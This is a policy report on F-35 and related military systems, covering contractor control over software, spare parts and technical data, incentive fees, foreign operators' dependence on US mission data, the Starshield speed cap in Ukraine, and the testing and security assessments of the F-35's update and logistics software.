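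Lockheed calculated in 2025 that suppliers had enough capacity for 95 per cent of F-35 parts. They fell short on 48 parts, or 2 per cent, but lacking just one of these may keep a jet from flying. The canopy, one of the scarcest parts, is among the main reasons some F-35s can't fly any missions. Corrosion takes up more time, and the program had not provided enough parts, equipment, data and staff to inspect and treat it.

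Air Force officials attributed the drop in 2025 to parts shortages, corrosion work and late software. The program had accepted new jets that couldn't fly missions because the aircraft's own software, not ALIS or ODIN, wasn't ready. The delay degraded the fleet, but officials knew about it when they accepted the jets.

ALIS and ODIN don't appear by name among the causes in the program office's study. They could still contribute, since a jet grounded by a missing record might be counted as a supply or maintenance problem. But the canopy shortage would exist even if every record were perfect, and better logistics software alone seems unlikely to bring the fleet back to its 2021 level.

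### The data missing from the recovery plan

The program office began a recovery plan in June 2025. By 2030, it wants F-35s to be able to perform at least one of their missions 80 per cent of the time, and all of them 65 per cent of the time. It says the American services need to spend $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal 2031 to meet these goals, over half of it on spare parts and repair materials. It warned that readiness would probably get worse before it got better.

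The plan includes some money for data for particular maintenance projects, but it doesn't establish which technical data the government needs overall, what it already has the right to use, or what the rest would cost. In 2014 GAO recommended a strategy to answer these questions, and the Pentagon agreed but still hasn't completed one. By 2023 many planned projects to let military maintainers do more repairs had never started, because the data cost too much or the negotiations took too long.

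Corrosion shows how the data problem overlaps with the others. In 2025 program officials and maintainers told GAO that the F-35 had significant corrosion that military personnel couldn't repair without contractor support, because they lacked the technical data. So a jet recorded as grounded by corrosion may also be waiting for a contractor. More data could shorten that wait, though it wouldn't prevent the corrosion. The Pentagon agreed in 2025 to assess whether maintainers on deployment have the data and authority they need, and expects to finish acting on this in 2029.

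The government also depends on its contractors to find out what it owns. It has legal title to F-35 spare parts that aren't installed on an aircraft, but GAO found that the government had no complete record of how many it had bought or where they all were. For some inventories in 2026, officials were using data that contractors gave them during site visits. A program office that relies on a contractor's list will have trouble discovering any parts the list leaves out.

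### Bonuses for missing the target

The program office pays Lockheed extra fees for good performance, partly to make up for its limited control over the work. GAO compared the minimum performance that earned a fee with what the services said they needed. In 2020 Lockheed could start earning a fee when the Air Force's F-35As were able to do all their missions 40 per cent of the time, while the Air Force required 72 per cent. By 2023 the minimum had risen to 52 per cent. The gap in 2020 was wider for the Marine Corps version, with a minimum of 23 per cent and a requirement of 75 per cent.

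Program officials told GAO that Lockheed has a lot of leverage in these negotiations and that the services' requirements were higher than contractors would consider possible. The officials also had to agree on one target for many countries and sign the contract on time. GAO doesn't say where the leverage comes from, but a customer that can't take the code and technical data to another company has little bargaining power, which presumably leads to easier targets for Lockheed.

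The two sides adjusted the results before calculating the fees. For instance, if a jet was unavailable because the Air Force had postponed its maintenance, Lockheed could ask that this not count against it. GAO found that the adjustments it reviewed seemed valid under the contract, but they moved Lockheed into a higher fee band for full mission capability in 19 of 39 performance periods. From 2020 through 2023, the company received about $114 million for readiness and supply. GAO estimates that it would have earned about $60 million under the unadjusted results.

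It is fair not to penalise a company for a delay the Air Force caused. The contract that runs from 2025 through 2028 goes further by paying only for supplying parts, which program officials consider easier for Lockheed to control. But Lockheed also plans much of the maintenance and manages depot work, and the new contract has no fee tied to how well it does these jobs. Lockheed can earn a fee while a lack of spares keeps 38 per cent of the jets from performing all their missions, compared with the recovery plan's target of 15 per cent.

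Lockheed's fees for supply through 2023 depended partly on how many parts arrived with usable electronic records. The government was paying this bonus while its own maintainers spent thousands of hours making up for bad data. Under the fee measures that GAO describes, Lockheed earns nothing for handing over source code or technical data, or for teaching military maintainers to manage without its help.

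Such fees can be useful even when the Pentagon relies on a single company. Pratt & Whitney has met its engine targets since 2022. GAO recommended that future contracts achieve better results, and suggested penalties, higher thresholds or no fees. The Pentagon's inspector general had asked for incentives that match what the services need. The Pentagon refused, partly because it couldn't change the current contract without lengthy negotiations. Program officials are now preparing for the contracts that begin in 2029.

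### The ten-year framework

On 22 October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed announced a framework for the next decade of the F-35. It provides for at least 850 aircraft for the American military, along with initial spare parts, modification kits and sustainment of the global fleet, according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried in Seapower Magazine as *Department of War and Lockheed Martin Finalize Landmark 10-Year F-35 Deal* (2026). *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that production would continue at 156 aircraft a year. If that rate holds for ten years, around 700 jets could go to foreign buyers.

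The deal isn't a procurement contract yet, although the Pentagon called it final. The Pentagon and Lockheed Martin still have to negotiate quantities and prices, and Congress has to authorise and fund the purchases. Both chambers' defence bills for 2027 would allow multiyear F-35 purchases (Satam, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*).

The Pentagon's announcement doesn't mention technical data, data rights or ownership of software. An under secretary said the agreement aligned "financial incentives with actual performance", which seems to answer GAO's criticism, but the announcement gives no targets or fees. The contracts that follow could still include those rights. A promise to buy 850 aircraft probably gives the government the best bargaining position it will have for years, and that position will be weaker once the contracts are signed.

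Lockheed also agreed to spend at least $7 billion of its own money on initiatives that support the F-35. Spending on factory equipment should have little effect on who controls the software, but Lockheed could claim tighter rights in any new logistics or maintenance programs it funds with this money. The 2027 House bill would make such claims harder, but only under new awards, so which rules apply could depend on whether Congress acts before the Pentagon signs.

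## What foreign operators' dependence on the United States shows

The United States can make another country's F-35s less useful by withholding updates and parts. The foreign air force owns the jets, but American companies write their software and make many of their parts, and their mission data comes from laboratories in the United States. Foreign fleets are therefore a good test of how far a supplier can degrade a weapon by stopping deliveries, but not of whether it can redirect one, because a jet that receives nothing new keeps behaving as it did before.

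### The "kill switch" dispute

The United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine from 3 to 11 March 2025, according to CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?*. During those days, an old rumour resurfaced that the Pentagon could remotely disable foreign F-35s. Some people online claimed that the aircraft's eight million lines of code hid a backdoor, and others urged Canada to cancel its order before Washington could "brick" the jets, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025).

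Belgium's chief of defence said he had "no indication that this is possible". The Swiss defence department said nobody could block the F-35 by interfering with its electronics from outside. Lockheed Martin referred reporters to both statements. On 18 March the F-35 program office said that "there is no kill switch".

No public evidence contradicts this. But the Belgian and Swiss statements are weaker than they sound, since neither country writes the aircraft's software. Their officials could describe what they had seen and what the Americans had told them, but probably couldn't have ruled out hidden code.

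*You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article on the defence news site The War Zone, also found no evidence of a switch, but argued that the United States doesn't need one. It pointed out that many of the jet's electronic boxes are sealed and have to go back to designated facilities for repair, because the operating country has nobody who knows how to fix them. The stealth coating also needs special equipment. Without American support, an air force could fly on its spare parts for a while, then take parts from some jets to keep others going.

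Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher at the British think tank RUSI, reached much the same view in RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*. He wrote that there is no kill switch, but that cutting off parts, updates, mission data or maintenance could quickly degrade a fleet and eventually make it unusable. The program office replied to such worries by promising all users "the full functionality and support they require". That promise states US intentions but does not address Bronk's point about what withdrawing support could do to a fleet.

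In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles, and blocked the delivery of jets and parts that Turkey had paid for. This shows that the United States will cut off an ally, but not how fast a fleet declines without American support, because the Turkish air force never got its jets.

### Where partners' mission data comes from

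Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the F-35 and renewed the request formally in 2006. The United States refused for good in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, judging that the partners were committed to the jet and would assume that Washington would always act in good faith. Other partners wanted the source code so that they could adapt the mission data themselves. In 2014 the head of the program announced a compromise: the partners would share laboratories in the United States (*Eglin getting two new F-35 labs*). Two years later, the official in charge of the work said that the partners still had "no indigenous capability" to create mission data, Air Force Reserve Command reported.

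The shared laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida belonged to the F-35 Partner Support Complex. The unit's web page, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, lists three of them.

| Laboratory | Countries it serves | Partner staff | American staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia/Canada/UK | Australia, Canada, United Kingdom | 40 British, 20 Australian | 30 |
| Norway/Italy | Norway, Italy | 8 Italian, 7 Norwegian | 35 |
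| MDx | All other foreign customers | None listed | 40 |

The foreign customers pay for all of this. Seven of the eleven that the wing names, including Japan, Poland and Belgium, belong to neither of the first two laboratories, so they relied on a laboratory with an all-American staff. In May 2026 the Air Force replaced the complex with a new unit, the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron, according to DVIDS's *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026). The basic arrangement seems to have survived. Mid Bay News (2026), a local outlet, reported that some countries send their own people to help produce and test the files, while others receive finished ones.

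A country with staff at Eglin can produce a file for its own fleet. Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describes Italy completing its first file "on its own". But the Italians did this inside an American complex, where security rules reserve certain functions for US citizens. American policy also bars the partners from independent test operations outside the continental United States. If Washington closed the laboratory to British engineers, they would still have their knowledge and presumably their old files, but they couldn't test a new file on the real electronics.

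Contractors also work on the foreign partners' laboratories. Lockheed won a contract worth up to $213.3 million for work that includes a second production and test line at the laboratory Britain and Australia use, due by July 2027. Shephard Media said it was meant to support "sovereign" reprogramming. Aviation Today reported that BAE Systems' work on the radar simulators used in testing covers the partners' laboratories as well as the American one.

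A country that receives finished files lacks one of the safeguards against redirection, because it has no laboratory of its own to check whether a file contains a false label, through error or malice. There is no publicly known case of a country receiving a file with a false label.

### How fast an aircraft loses value

An F-35 with an old mission data file still flies, and its pilot still gets warnings about every radar that hasn't changed. The aircraft's systems also use the file's data on enemy air defences, together with the jet's stealth characteristics, to plan the route on which radars are least likely to detect it. If the enemy has moved or modified its radars since the file was last updated, the pilot may follow a route that is no longer safe.

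No public source gives a figure for how quickly an F-35 fleet would decline after losing access to new files. TWZ expected it to decline "soon enough", and Bronk called the decline "rapid". The old peacetime schedule of one or two new files a year allows a rough estimate. A six-month-old file was normal then, so a partner that lost access for a few months in peacetime would probably notice little. Wartime updates, however, are "rapid and frequent", according to Sweetman.

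In a war, how quickly a file of radar data goes out of date depends on how often the enemy modifies its radars. In a hypothetical case, a file describes 100 hostile radars. If the enemy modifies one a month, the file is wrong about three of them after three months. If it modifies five a week, the file could be wrong about 65 by then. A single wrong entry could matter more than all the others if it describes a missile battery on the planned route.

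A foreign fleet cut off from American support would probably find the loss of parts more urgent than the loss of software updates. If it missed a yearly software release, it would be flying with the version everyone else had used the year before. But even American squadrons with full support run short of parts. A fleet cut off from supplies would start with the spares in its own warehouses, and countries don't generally publish how long those would last.

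The Aviationist notes that neither ALIS nor ODIN connects to the flight controls, so a jet that lost them would remain flyable but become much harder to maintain.

### Filters on the data that partners send back

Some foreign partners also feared that Lockheed and the US military could work out when and where their aircraft were flying, because ALIS sent every country's maintenance data to Lockheed. According to Pentagon documents described in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* (Insinna, 2019), at least two countries threatened to leave the program or stop sending data. The documents didn't name the countries. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who then ran the program, said that no partner had ever made such a threat to him.

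In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed $26 million to develop a system that lets each country control which of its data is sent out. Winter said in 2019 that countries with aircraft had received the system.

The filter protects a country's secrets, but the country still depends just as much on what it receives. A partner that sends less data may even get slower help with a fault, since Lockheed's engineers have less to work with. The partners also had to trust Lockheed to build the filter, even though they were worried about its access to their data.

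### Israel's separate arrangement

Israel negotiated much more freedom than any other operator. According to TWZ, it is the only one with a deal to fly its jets outside the ALIS/ODIN network, install its own software on them and do the heaviest maintenance itself. It still has to get spare parts from abroad, though it seems to have some extra sources.

Israel is less independent than this suggests. The F-35 Joint Program Office said in a contract notice that it intends to buy ODIN support for Israel from Lockheed without competition, on the grounds that only one company can do the work. The contract would cover on-site help with major ODIN upgrades, integration testing, dedicated contractor staff and maintenance of a "Virtual Private ALIS Cloud" server. The office expects to award it in early 2027.

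Judging by the server's name, Israel probably runs a private copy of the system, which would reconcile the two accounts. The private copy keeps Israel's data off the shared network, but Lockheed still writes and upgrades the software. Israel is also among the countries that pay for mission data support from Eglin. If support stopped, this arrangement should let Israel keep flying longer than other customers and add its own programs in the meantime, but it would lose the next ODIN upgrade. A private server also wouldn't protect Israel from an upgrade that had been compromised at Lockheed.

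### The jammers on Ukraine's F-16s

Ukraine's F-16s carry AN/ALQ-131 pods, which jam Russian radars. When the Russians change frequency, somebody has to reprogram the pods. The US Air Force's 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron reprogrammed them for Ukraine, according to TWZ.

During the suspension of March 2025, Forbes reported that this support had stopped. RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025) repeated the report on 9 March. Forbes warned that the pods' programming "could become obsolete in a short time", as quoted by Zona Militar. European politicians soon treated the pause as fact. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, said Germany might consider cancelling its F-35s if Washington restricted them as it had Ukraine's F-16s.

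Unlike the general suspension from 3 to 11 March, the pause in jammer support is not well established. The other articles mostly repeat Forbes, and neither government appears to have confirmed it. According to RBC-Ukraine's *How long can Ukraine's F-16s last without US support?* (2025), the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express was only guessing when it said the halt might concern the pods' software. Euromaidan Press' later article *Will Trump stop Ukraine’s F-16s from jamming Russian radars?* described a cut-off as a future possibility, which suggests that the support had continued or resumed. In May the State Department approved up to $350 million of F-16 support for Ukraine, including software upgrades, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Up to $350 Million in Ukraine F-16 Training, Support* (2025).

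If the pause happened and ended with the wider suspension, it lasted about a week. None of these reports measured its effect on the jamming. The pause would have been a political decision carried out by a government squadron, so it isn't evidence of whether a contractor can be trusted. It does show that Ukraine depended on engineers in the United States to keep the pods useful, even though European countries had given it the jets.

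An intruder or a faulty process at the supplier could interrupt the same deliveries. Either could also replace a good file with a bad one that looks genuine, whereas a political cut-off leaves the country with its last good file.

### The speed limit on Ukraine's drones

A much better documented interruption began on the night of 13–14 October 2026. Ukrainian drones and vehicles lost their connection to Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network, when they exceeded a speed that ranged from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit and the vehicle. A defence ministry official quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*, said SpaceX gave Ukraine's forces no notice. By the next day the links worked up to about 160 km/h, but the Russian jet-powered drones that Ukraine's interceptors chase fly at around 400 km/h. One unit cancelled missions,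 and a commander said the limit had halted his unit's medium-range strikes.

The speed cap degraded drones across a whole country at once without any change to the drones themselves, because it was in a network that they needed. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry said that speeds were back to normal (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). On 12 November, Zoria (2026) reported in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that the cap had returned.

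Three explanations circulated for the October limit:

- *The government ordered it.* Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and reached the Pentagon's leaders as a message to slow the service, in a story carried as The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US government owns and controls Starshield.
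- *The contractor decided it.* People familiar with the matter told CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* that the restrictions followed from Musk's own decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to the service's terms of use, according to Carter (2026), in *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*.
- *It was a fault.* The White House at one point called it a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), a news summary.

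A fault seems the least likely explanation for the speed limit on Ukraine's Starshield terminals. Ukraine drove vehicles carrying the terminals into other European countries, where the terminals worked normally, and President Zelensky concluded that somebody had planned the limit. A wrong regional setting could produce the same result, but Carter reported that Musk later said SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that allowed lethal drone strikes. If Musk meant the speed limit, it was deliberate.

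Ukrainian crews would have seen the same thing on their screens in all three cases, but the difference matters greatly to the American military. If the White House gave the order, the network was used as its owner wanted, but if Musk decided alone, a contractor degraded weapons during a war without any military decision. According to h.ua, Hegseth said that Washington had ordered no limits and that the provider's terms entitled it to make such decisions. That general permission isn't an informed choice about this particular limit. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, and Senator Elizabeth Warren warned of an "enormous risk" to the United States if Musk had throttled the service (Carter (2026), *Warren warns of 'enormous risk' to US if Musk throttled Starshield*).

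In an earlier case, the contractor does seem to have acted alone. Three people told Reuters that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive, Musk told a SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, and staff switched off at least a hundred terminals (carried by GCN as *Musk cuts Starlink access during Ukraine counteroffensive*). The exact date, the reason and the length of the outage remain unclear, according to the version in Insurance Journal (2025). Neither case proves that a company could do the same to a fighter, because Starlink is a communications service and an F-35 doesn't need a live link to its maker to fly. The cases are more relevant to drones, which often do need one.

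### What buyers have concluded

In March 2025 Portugal's defence minister suggested that the United States might restrict the use, maintenance or parts of an American jet. Days later Canada began reviewing its order for 88 F-35s. In the newsletter article *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*, Kauffmann (2026) used the Starshield limit to ask whether Sweden's Gripen would leave Canada more independent.

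Bronk argues that if Washington were actively trying to stop an ally from defending itself, the ally would have far bigger problems than its F-35s. Most NATO members rely on American forces to destroy enemy air defences, run command networks and resupply munitions. He thinks most European governments should fill those gaps before replacing American weapons, and should keep buying the F-35 where Europe has no equivalent.

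This is convincing for a complete break with the United States. It is less convincing for a smaller dispute, in which Washington still supports an ally but withholds one service to get a concession. Zelensky believed the Starshield limit was such a case, meant to punish the refusal to stop strikes on Russian oil refineries. If he was right, a country could lose part of a weapon's usefulness for ten days while remaining a US ally.

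The dependence also limits what Washington can do without harming its own interests. Foreign companies make parts for the F-35, and cutting off one customer would frighten the others. Greg Bagwell, a retired senior Royal Air Force officer, noted that BAE Systems earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and 26 per cent in Britain.

European air forces were still receiving F-35s in September 2026. The Chinese military's news site, which has an obvious interest in the point, stressed that the core source code and mission systems remained under American control (China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026)). Tinline (2026) argued in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that Britain could develop more of its own military technology without giving up the alliance. In November, Björn Beam,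 a former CIA officer, warned that Morocco wouldn't fully control any F-35s it bought, because it would need Washington for updates (Hessoun's *F-35 : un ex-officier de la CIA prévient que le Maroc dépendrait* (2026)).

In its statement dismissing the kill switch, the Swiss government also said that full independence would require Switzerland to develop its weapons and all their components itself. It considered this neither realistic nor affordable.

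## What military tests of updates, security and offline operation found

Most foreign operators have to take the F-35's software largely on trust, but the American military has tested it. It has flown new versions before squadrons got them, sent its own hackers against the ground systems, and switched off a server to see how maintainers coped. The flight tests have produced the most detailed public results. Most of the security findings are secret, and the offline trials were small.

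### Thirteen versions of one update

30R08 is the last software release planned for F-35s with the older TR-2 mission computers. The program expected to make three development versions and send the finished release to squadrons in March 2023. By the end of September 2025, it had made at least thirteen versions and had still not sent the release to squadrons. *F-35 Lightning II*, the fiscal 2025 report on the program by the test office DOT&E, says the previous two releases also needed more versions than planned.

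| Release | Versions planned | Versions needed | From first test flight to squadrons | All planned functions delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months, and still unreleased | No |

Fixes and additions to 30R08 kept breaking other things. Extra versions alone wouldn't have been a bad sign, since engineers test software to find and fix faults.

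Most of these findings come from the American operational test team, which British and Australian test units joined in fiscal 2024. In February 2024 the team issued a stop-test order, a formal refusal to continue testing, because the software was unstable and had two Category I deficiencies, the most serious class. According to POGO's *Uncorrected Design Flaws, Cyber-Vulnerabilities, and Unreliability Plague the F-35 Program* (2020), this class covers anything that could kill or badly injure someone, destroy or seriously damage the aircraft, or critically restrict a unit's combat readiness.

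The team allowed limited testing to resume in October 2024 and completed one test with a guided bomb. It spent most of the next year flying unfinished versions to help the developers find faults. Full combat missions with 30R08 began only in September 2025, during a large exercise, so DOT&E couldn't yet say whether the release would be effective in combat.

During fiscal 2025 the team wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them Category I. Many described problems with functions that had worked in earlier releases, which programmers call *regressions*. Functions share code, memory and data, so a change to how the software tracks one kind of target may disrupt another function that uses the same data. Testers catch regressions by repeating old tests on the new version, and DOT&E concluded that the developers hadn't done enough of this retesting.

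An ordinary update can therefore remove a capability a weapon had the day before, without an intruder or bad intent. The problem was older than 30R08. DOT&E had reported in 2024 that new releases often made functions from earlier ones unstable. It also found that trying to deliver a release every six months had delayed new capabilities compared with the original schedule. The public reports don't identify the broken functions, so they are good evidence that a routine update can degrade a fighter, but they don't show that one has redirected it.

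The independent testers kept these faults from reaching the squadrons, which is a strong argument for independent testing. But the problems in 30R08 were easier to notice than a rare fault would be, because the software was unstable in flight.

The tests were also less independent than the two-stage plan suggests. The program had converted most of its development aircraft to newer computers, so the operational team flew many of the development tests of 30R08 itself. This involved experienced military pilots early, but it also meant that the people who would later judge the release had helped debug it, and that fewer separate groups examined it.

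### What the testers couldn't see

When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to restart them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. ALIS, the jet's logistics system, doesn't record these restarts automatically, and pilots seldom enter them by hand because doing so is cumbersome. Only proprietary tools used by the contractor's engineers can identify them, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, which covers fiscal 2024. So Lockheed may know more than the government about how often its software fails in the air. For several years, DOT&E has asked the program to make the aircraft and its logistics system log the restarts.

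The test team also lacks aircraft. It wants eight fully capable jets for each set of missions but has to plan for twelve because some will be broken on the day. Delays in funding and contracts have made this difficult.

Testers can use a simulator for some missions, particularly those against dense air defences that no American test range can reproduce. Lockheed was originally supposed to build the F-35 simulator. POGO compared this to paying a student to write their own exam, and reported that the company had produced nothing usable between 2001 and 2015. The Navy then took over and finished the simulator, which still needed Lockheed's computer model of the aircraft. If that model wrongly shows the jet detecting a radar, a mission that succeeds in the simulator may fail in reality, so engineers must compare the model with real flights before testers rely on it. The program expected to finish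 that work for 30R08 in early fiscal 2027, several years after squadrons were due to receive the release.

Other weapons have similar gaps. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that recent programs for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. Testers who can realistically simulate only two missiles can't find out how an update changes a ship's response to others.

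### The jets accepted with reduced software

The newest F-35s have TR-3 equipment, which includes faster processors, more memory and new cockpit displays. The mission software didn't work properly on it, so the services refused to accept these jets for a year from July 2023, and Lockheed parked them as they were built. The program made the software more stable by switching off some combat functions that older F-35s already had. In July 2024 the program office, the services and Lockheed agreed to begin deliveries with this reduced version.

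By the end of September 2025 the company had delivered 158 TR-3 aircraft, about a fifth of the 812 F-35s produced for the American services. DOT&E considered none of them combat-capable. Stefano D'Urso pointed out in The Aviationist in March 2026 that these aircraft were still useful for training and testing, and that more than 650 older jets were unaffected.

TR-3 affected the fleet more than 30R08 did, since it left 158 jets unfit for combat and 30R08 never reached a squadron. But the officials who accepted the TR-3 jets knew that functions were missing and preferred a limited aircraft to a parked one, which makes it a military decision. A commander who knows that a function is missing can also give the mission to another jet, rather than send the aircraft in the belief that the function works.

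The services knowingly accepted TR-3 jets with reduced capability, but they had not measured the reduction. Some months after the first deliveries, DOT&E wrote that the limits on the aircraft's combat capability "are not known". The timetable for restoring the missing functions was also unknown. A year later, nobody had completed a dedicated operational test of a TR-3 jet in its production form.

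### Breaking in with permission

The Pentagon mainly uses two kinds of security test on weapons. In a *cooperative assessment*, testers work with the people who run a system to examine how it is set up and list its weaknesses. In an *adversarial assessment*, a military "red team" plays the enemy and tries to disrupt the system's work, which also shows whether the defenders notice and how well they recover. A weakness on the cooperative team's list may be harmless in practice, and several minor ones may combine into a serious one.

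In 2023 military testers did both to each level of ALIS.

| Part of ALIS | Cooperative assessment | Adversarial assessment |
|---|---|---|
| National server and a related support unit, Eglin Air Force Base | 27 March–7 April | 10–21 July |
| Top-level unit, Lockheed Martin, Fort Worth | 10–14 April | 21 August–1 September |
| Squadron server on newer hardware | 15–25 May, Eglin | 11–22 September, Yuma |

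The program had become more willing to allow such tests. According to POGO, it cancelled a series of them in 2015 for fear of damaging the software, and testers still worked only in isolated laboratories as late as 2020. By 2023 they could spend nearly two weeks attacking the top-level unit in Fort Worth.

The results of the F-35 tests are secret. The released version of DOT&E's 2024 assessment omits them but gives the dates and places of the tests. DOT&E's later public reports give only a few details. Testers wrote several deficiency reports from the 2023 work, and the program closed some reports during fiscal 2024. "Many" security deficiencies remained across the F-35 program. In fiscal 2025 the program fixed more of them, and testers found others.

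The system has weaknesses that people are working to fix. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them would let an intruder ground a squadron or tamper with an update, or only read a parts list. Keeping the details secret is reasonable while the flaws remain open, but it limits what the published test results can show about contractor control.

Two other tests covered parts of the system more directly relevant to redirection. In 2021 and 2022, testers put an F-35 in a shielded chamber to examine a new mode of its friend-or-foe identification. In fiscal 2024, they began cooperative and adversarial assessments of the American laboratory that produces mission data files, and continued them into the following year. The public reports omit the results of both tests as well.

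Testers have examined the actual aircraft less thoroughly. The program offered them only jets that would never fly again, which its engineers were also using to develop software. A security test can disable the computer it examines, so the testers had to limit their tests. The program has since set aside a retired test aircraft for them and expected to have it ready in late 2025.

### Missed tests and missing testers

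The F-35 security team planned nine tests for fiscal 2025 and carried out three. It had lost many of its people that year, and the program office had given other work priority for funding. DOT&E said planners had moved the missed tests to fiscal 2026. Some tests planned for fiscal 2024 had already slipped because of problems with the team's readiness and a lack of equipment to test.

In June 2024, squadrons began to receive a newer version of ALIS than the one testers attacked in 2023, with new operating systems and database software. DOT&E requires a security test of every major ALIS update, and said in its fiscal 2024 report that the program had so far complied. But it warned that frequent releases were stretching the test teams. Until the Pentagon has more of these teams, DOT&E expects units to receive some software that nobody has fully tested for security.

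This weakens the case for fast updates. A patch can fix a known vulnerability sooner, but a program that issues one every few weeks can't test each one as thoroughly as testers examined the Fort Worth unit in 2023, when they made one visit of five days and another of twelve.

In its annual report of March 2026, DOT&E recommends security assessments of software factories, where companies write and build the software, and of the relevant suppliers. These would be done in addition to testing the finished releases. They would suit continuous authorisation, under which approval of the factory already replaces a check of each release.

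According to the same report, DOT&E judged in fiscal 2025 whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face. Six could, four couldn't and two could in part, and the main reason for the failures was vulnerability to cyberattack. Only 30 per cent of systems had passed over the previous nine years, so this looks like progress, but the sample is small and the systems differ from year to year. Red teams had already found Pentagon networks harder to breach in fiscal 2018, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, but DOT&E thought attackers were improving at least as fast.

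DOT&E now has far fewer people to follow these issues. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop work that the law doesn't require. Its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said that a review had found redundant functions and that the change would save $300 million a year. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

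The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, some in fields they didn't know. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Losing most of their colleagues may have inclined them to think so, but they also named a specific gap in electronic warfare, the field that mission data files belong to. The cuts reduced the number of people outside the program who can reject a weak test plan or tell Congress what a test found. The crews who stopped 30R08 belong to the services, so the cuts didn't abolish them.

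### The Army's memo on its command network

An official can also find serious security problems without a long series of tests. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, $100 million to build a prototype command network with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. The network, called Next Generation Command and Control, combines the data and applications that commanders use to direct a battle.

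On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for the prototype's security authorisation, described it in a memo as "very high risk". He warned that an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access. Stone, who saw the memo for Reuters, quoted Chiulli as writing that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". The Army also couldn't control which users saw which data, or see what they did with it.

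If somebody alters a friendly unit's position on a commander's map, investigators need the missing activity records to find out who did it and what else has changed.

The Army replied that it had already mitigated several of the problems, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Its chief information officer said most had taken days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work, according to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a news summary from Particle.news. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform (Reuters, 2025). Palantir's statement doesn't necessarily contradict the memo, which also covered other companies' applications running on the network.

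These explanations are plausible for an early prototype, but they all come from organisations that want the program to succeed, and a fix needs a new test to confirm that it works. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, still in partnership with Palantir, to lead the network's common data layer as it expands across the force, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril to lead NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026).

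The memo shows that the approval process partly worked. An official reviewed a contractor's system, described its flaws plainly and warned the Army's leaders of the risk. Anyone who let soldiers use the prototype after reading the memo knew the risk. The public learned of the problems only because someone gave the memo to reporters.

### Six flying days without the squadron server

If an attack or a fault disables the F-35's logistics system, the damage depends on how long squadrons can manage without it. In 2016 officials gave a figure of about 30 days, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it.

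Defense News' *Could Connectivity Failure Ground F-35?* (2016) reports a Lockheed Martin vice president's statement that an F-35 squadron could work for about 30 days without a link to its country's national server, while the squadron's own server kept running and stored the data until the link returned. The same article reports that the Pentagon told GAO the fleet could operate without a connection for up to 30 days while maintainers tracked their work offline. The program's chief, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, went further, saying the jets could fly for at least 30 days without support from ALIS, the jet's logistics system, according to Fortune's *F-35 Glitches Could Ground Fleet* (2016).

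General Ellen Pawlikowski, who ran the Air Force's supply and maintenance command, compared ALIS to a laptop, which works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. Maintainers could refuel a jet and replace a part from their own stock without ALIS, she said, but they eventually had to report the replacement so that the supply chain would send another part.

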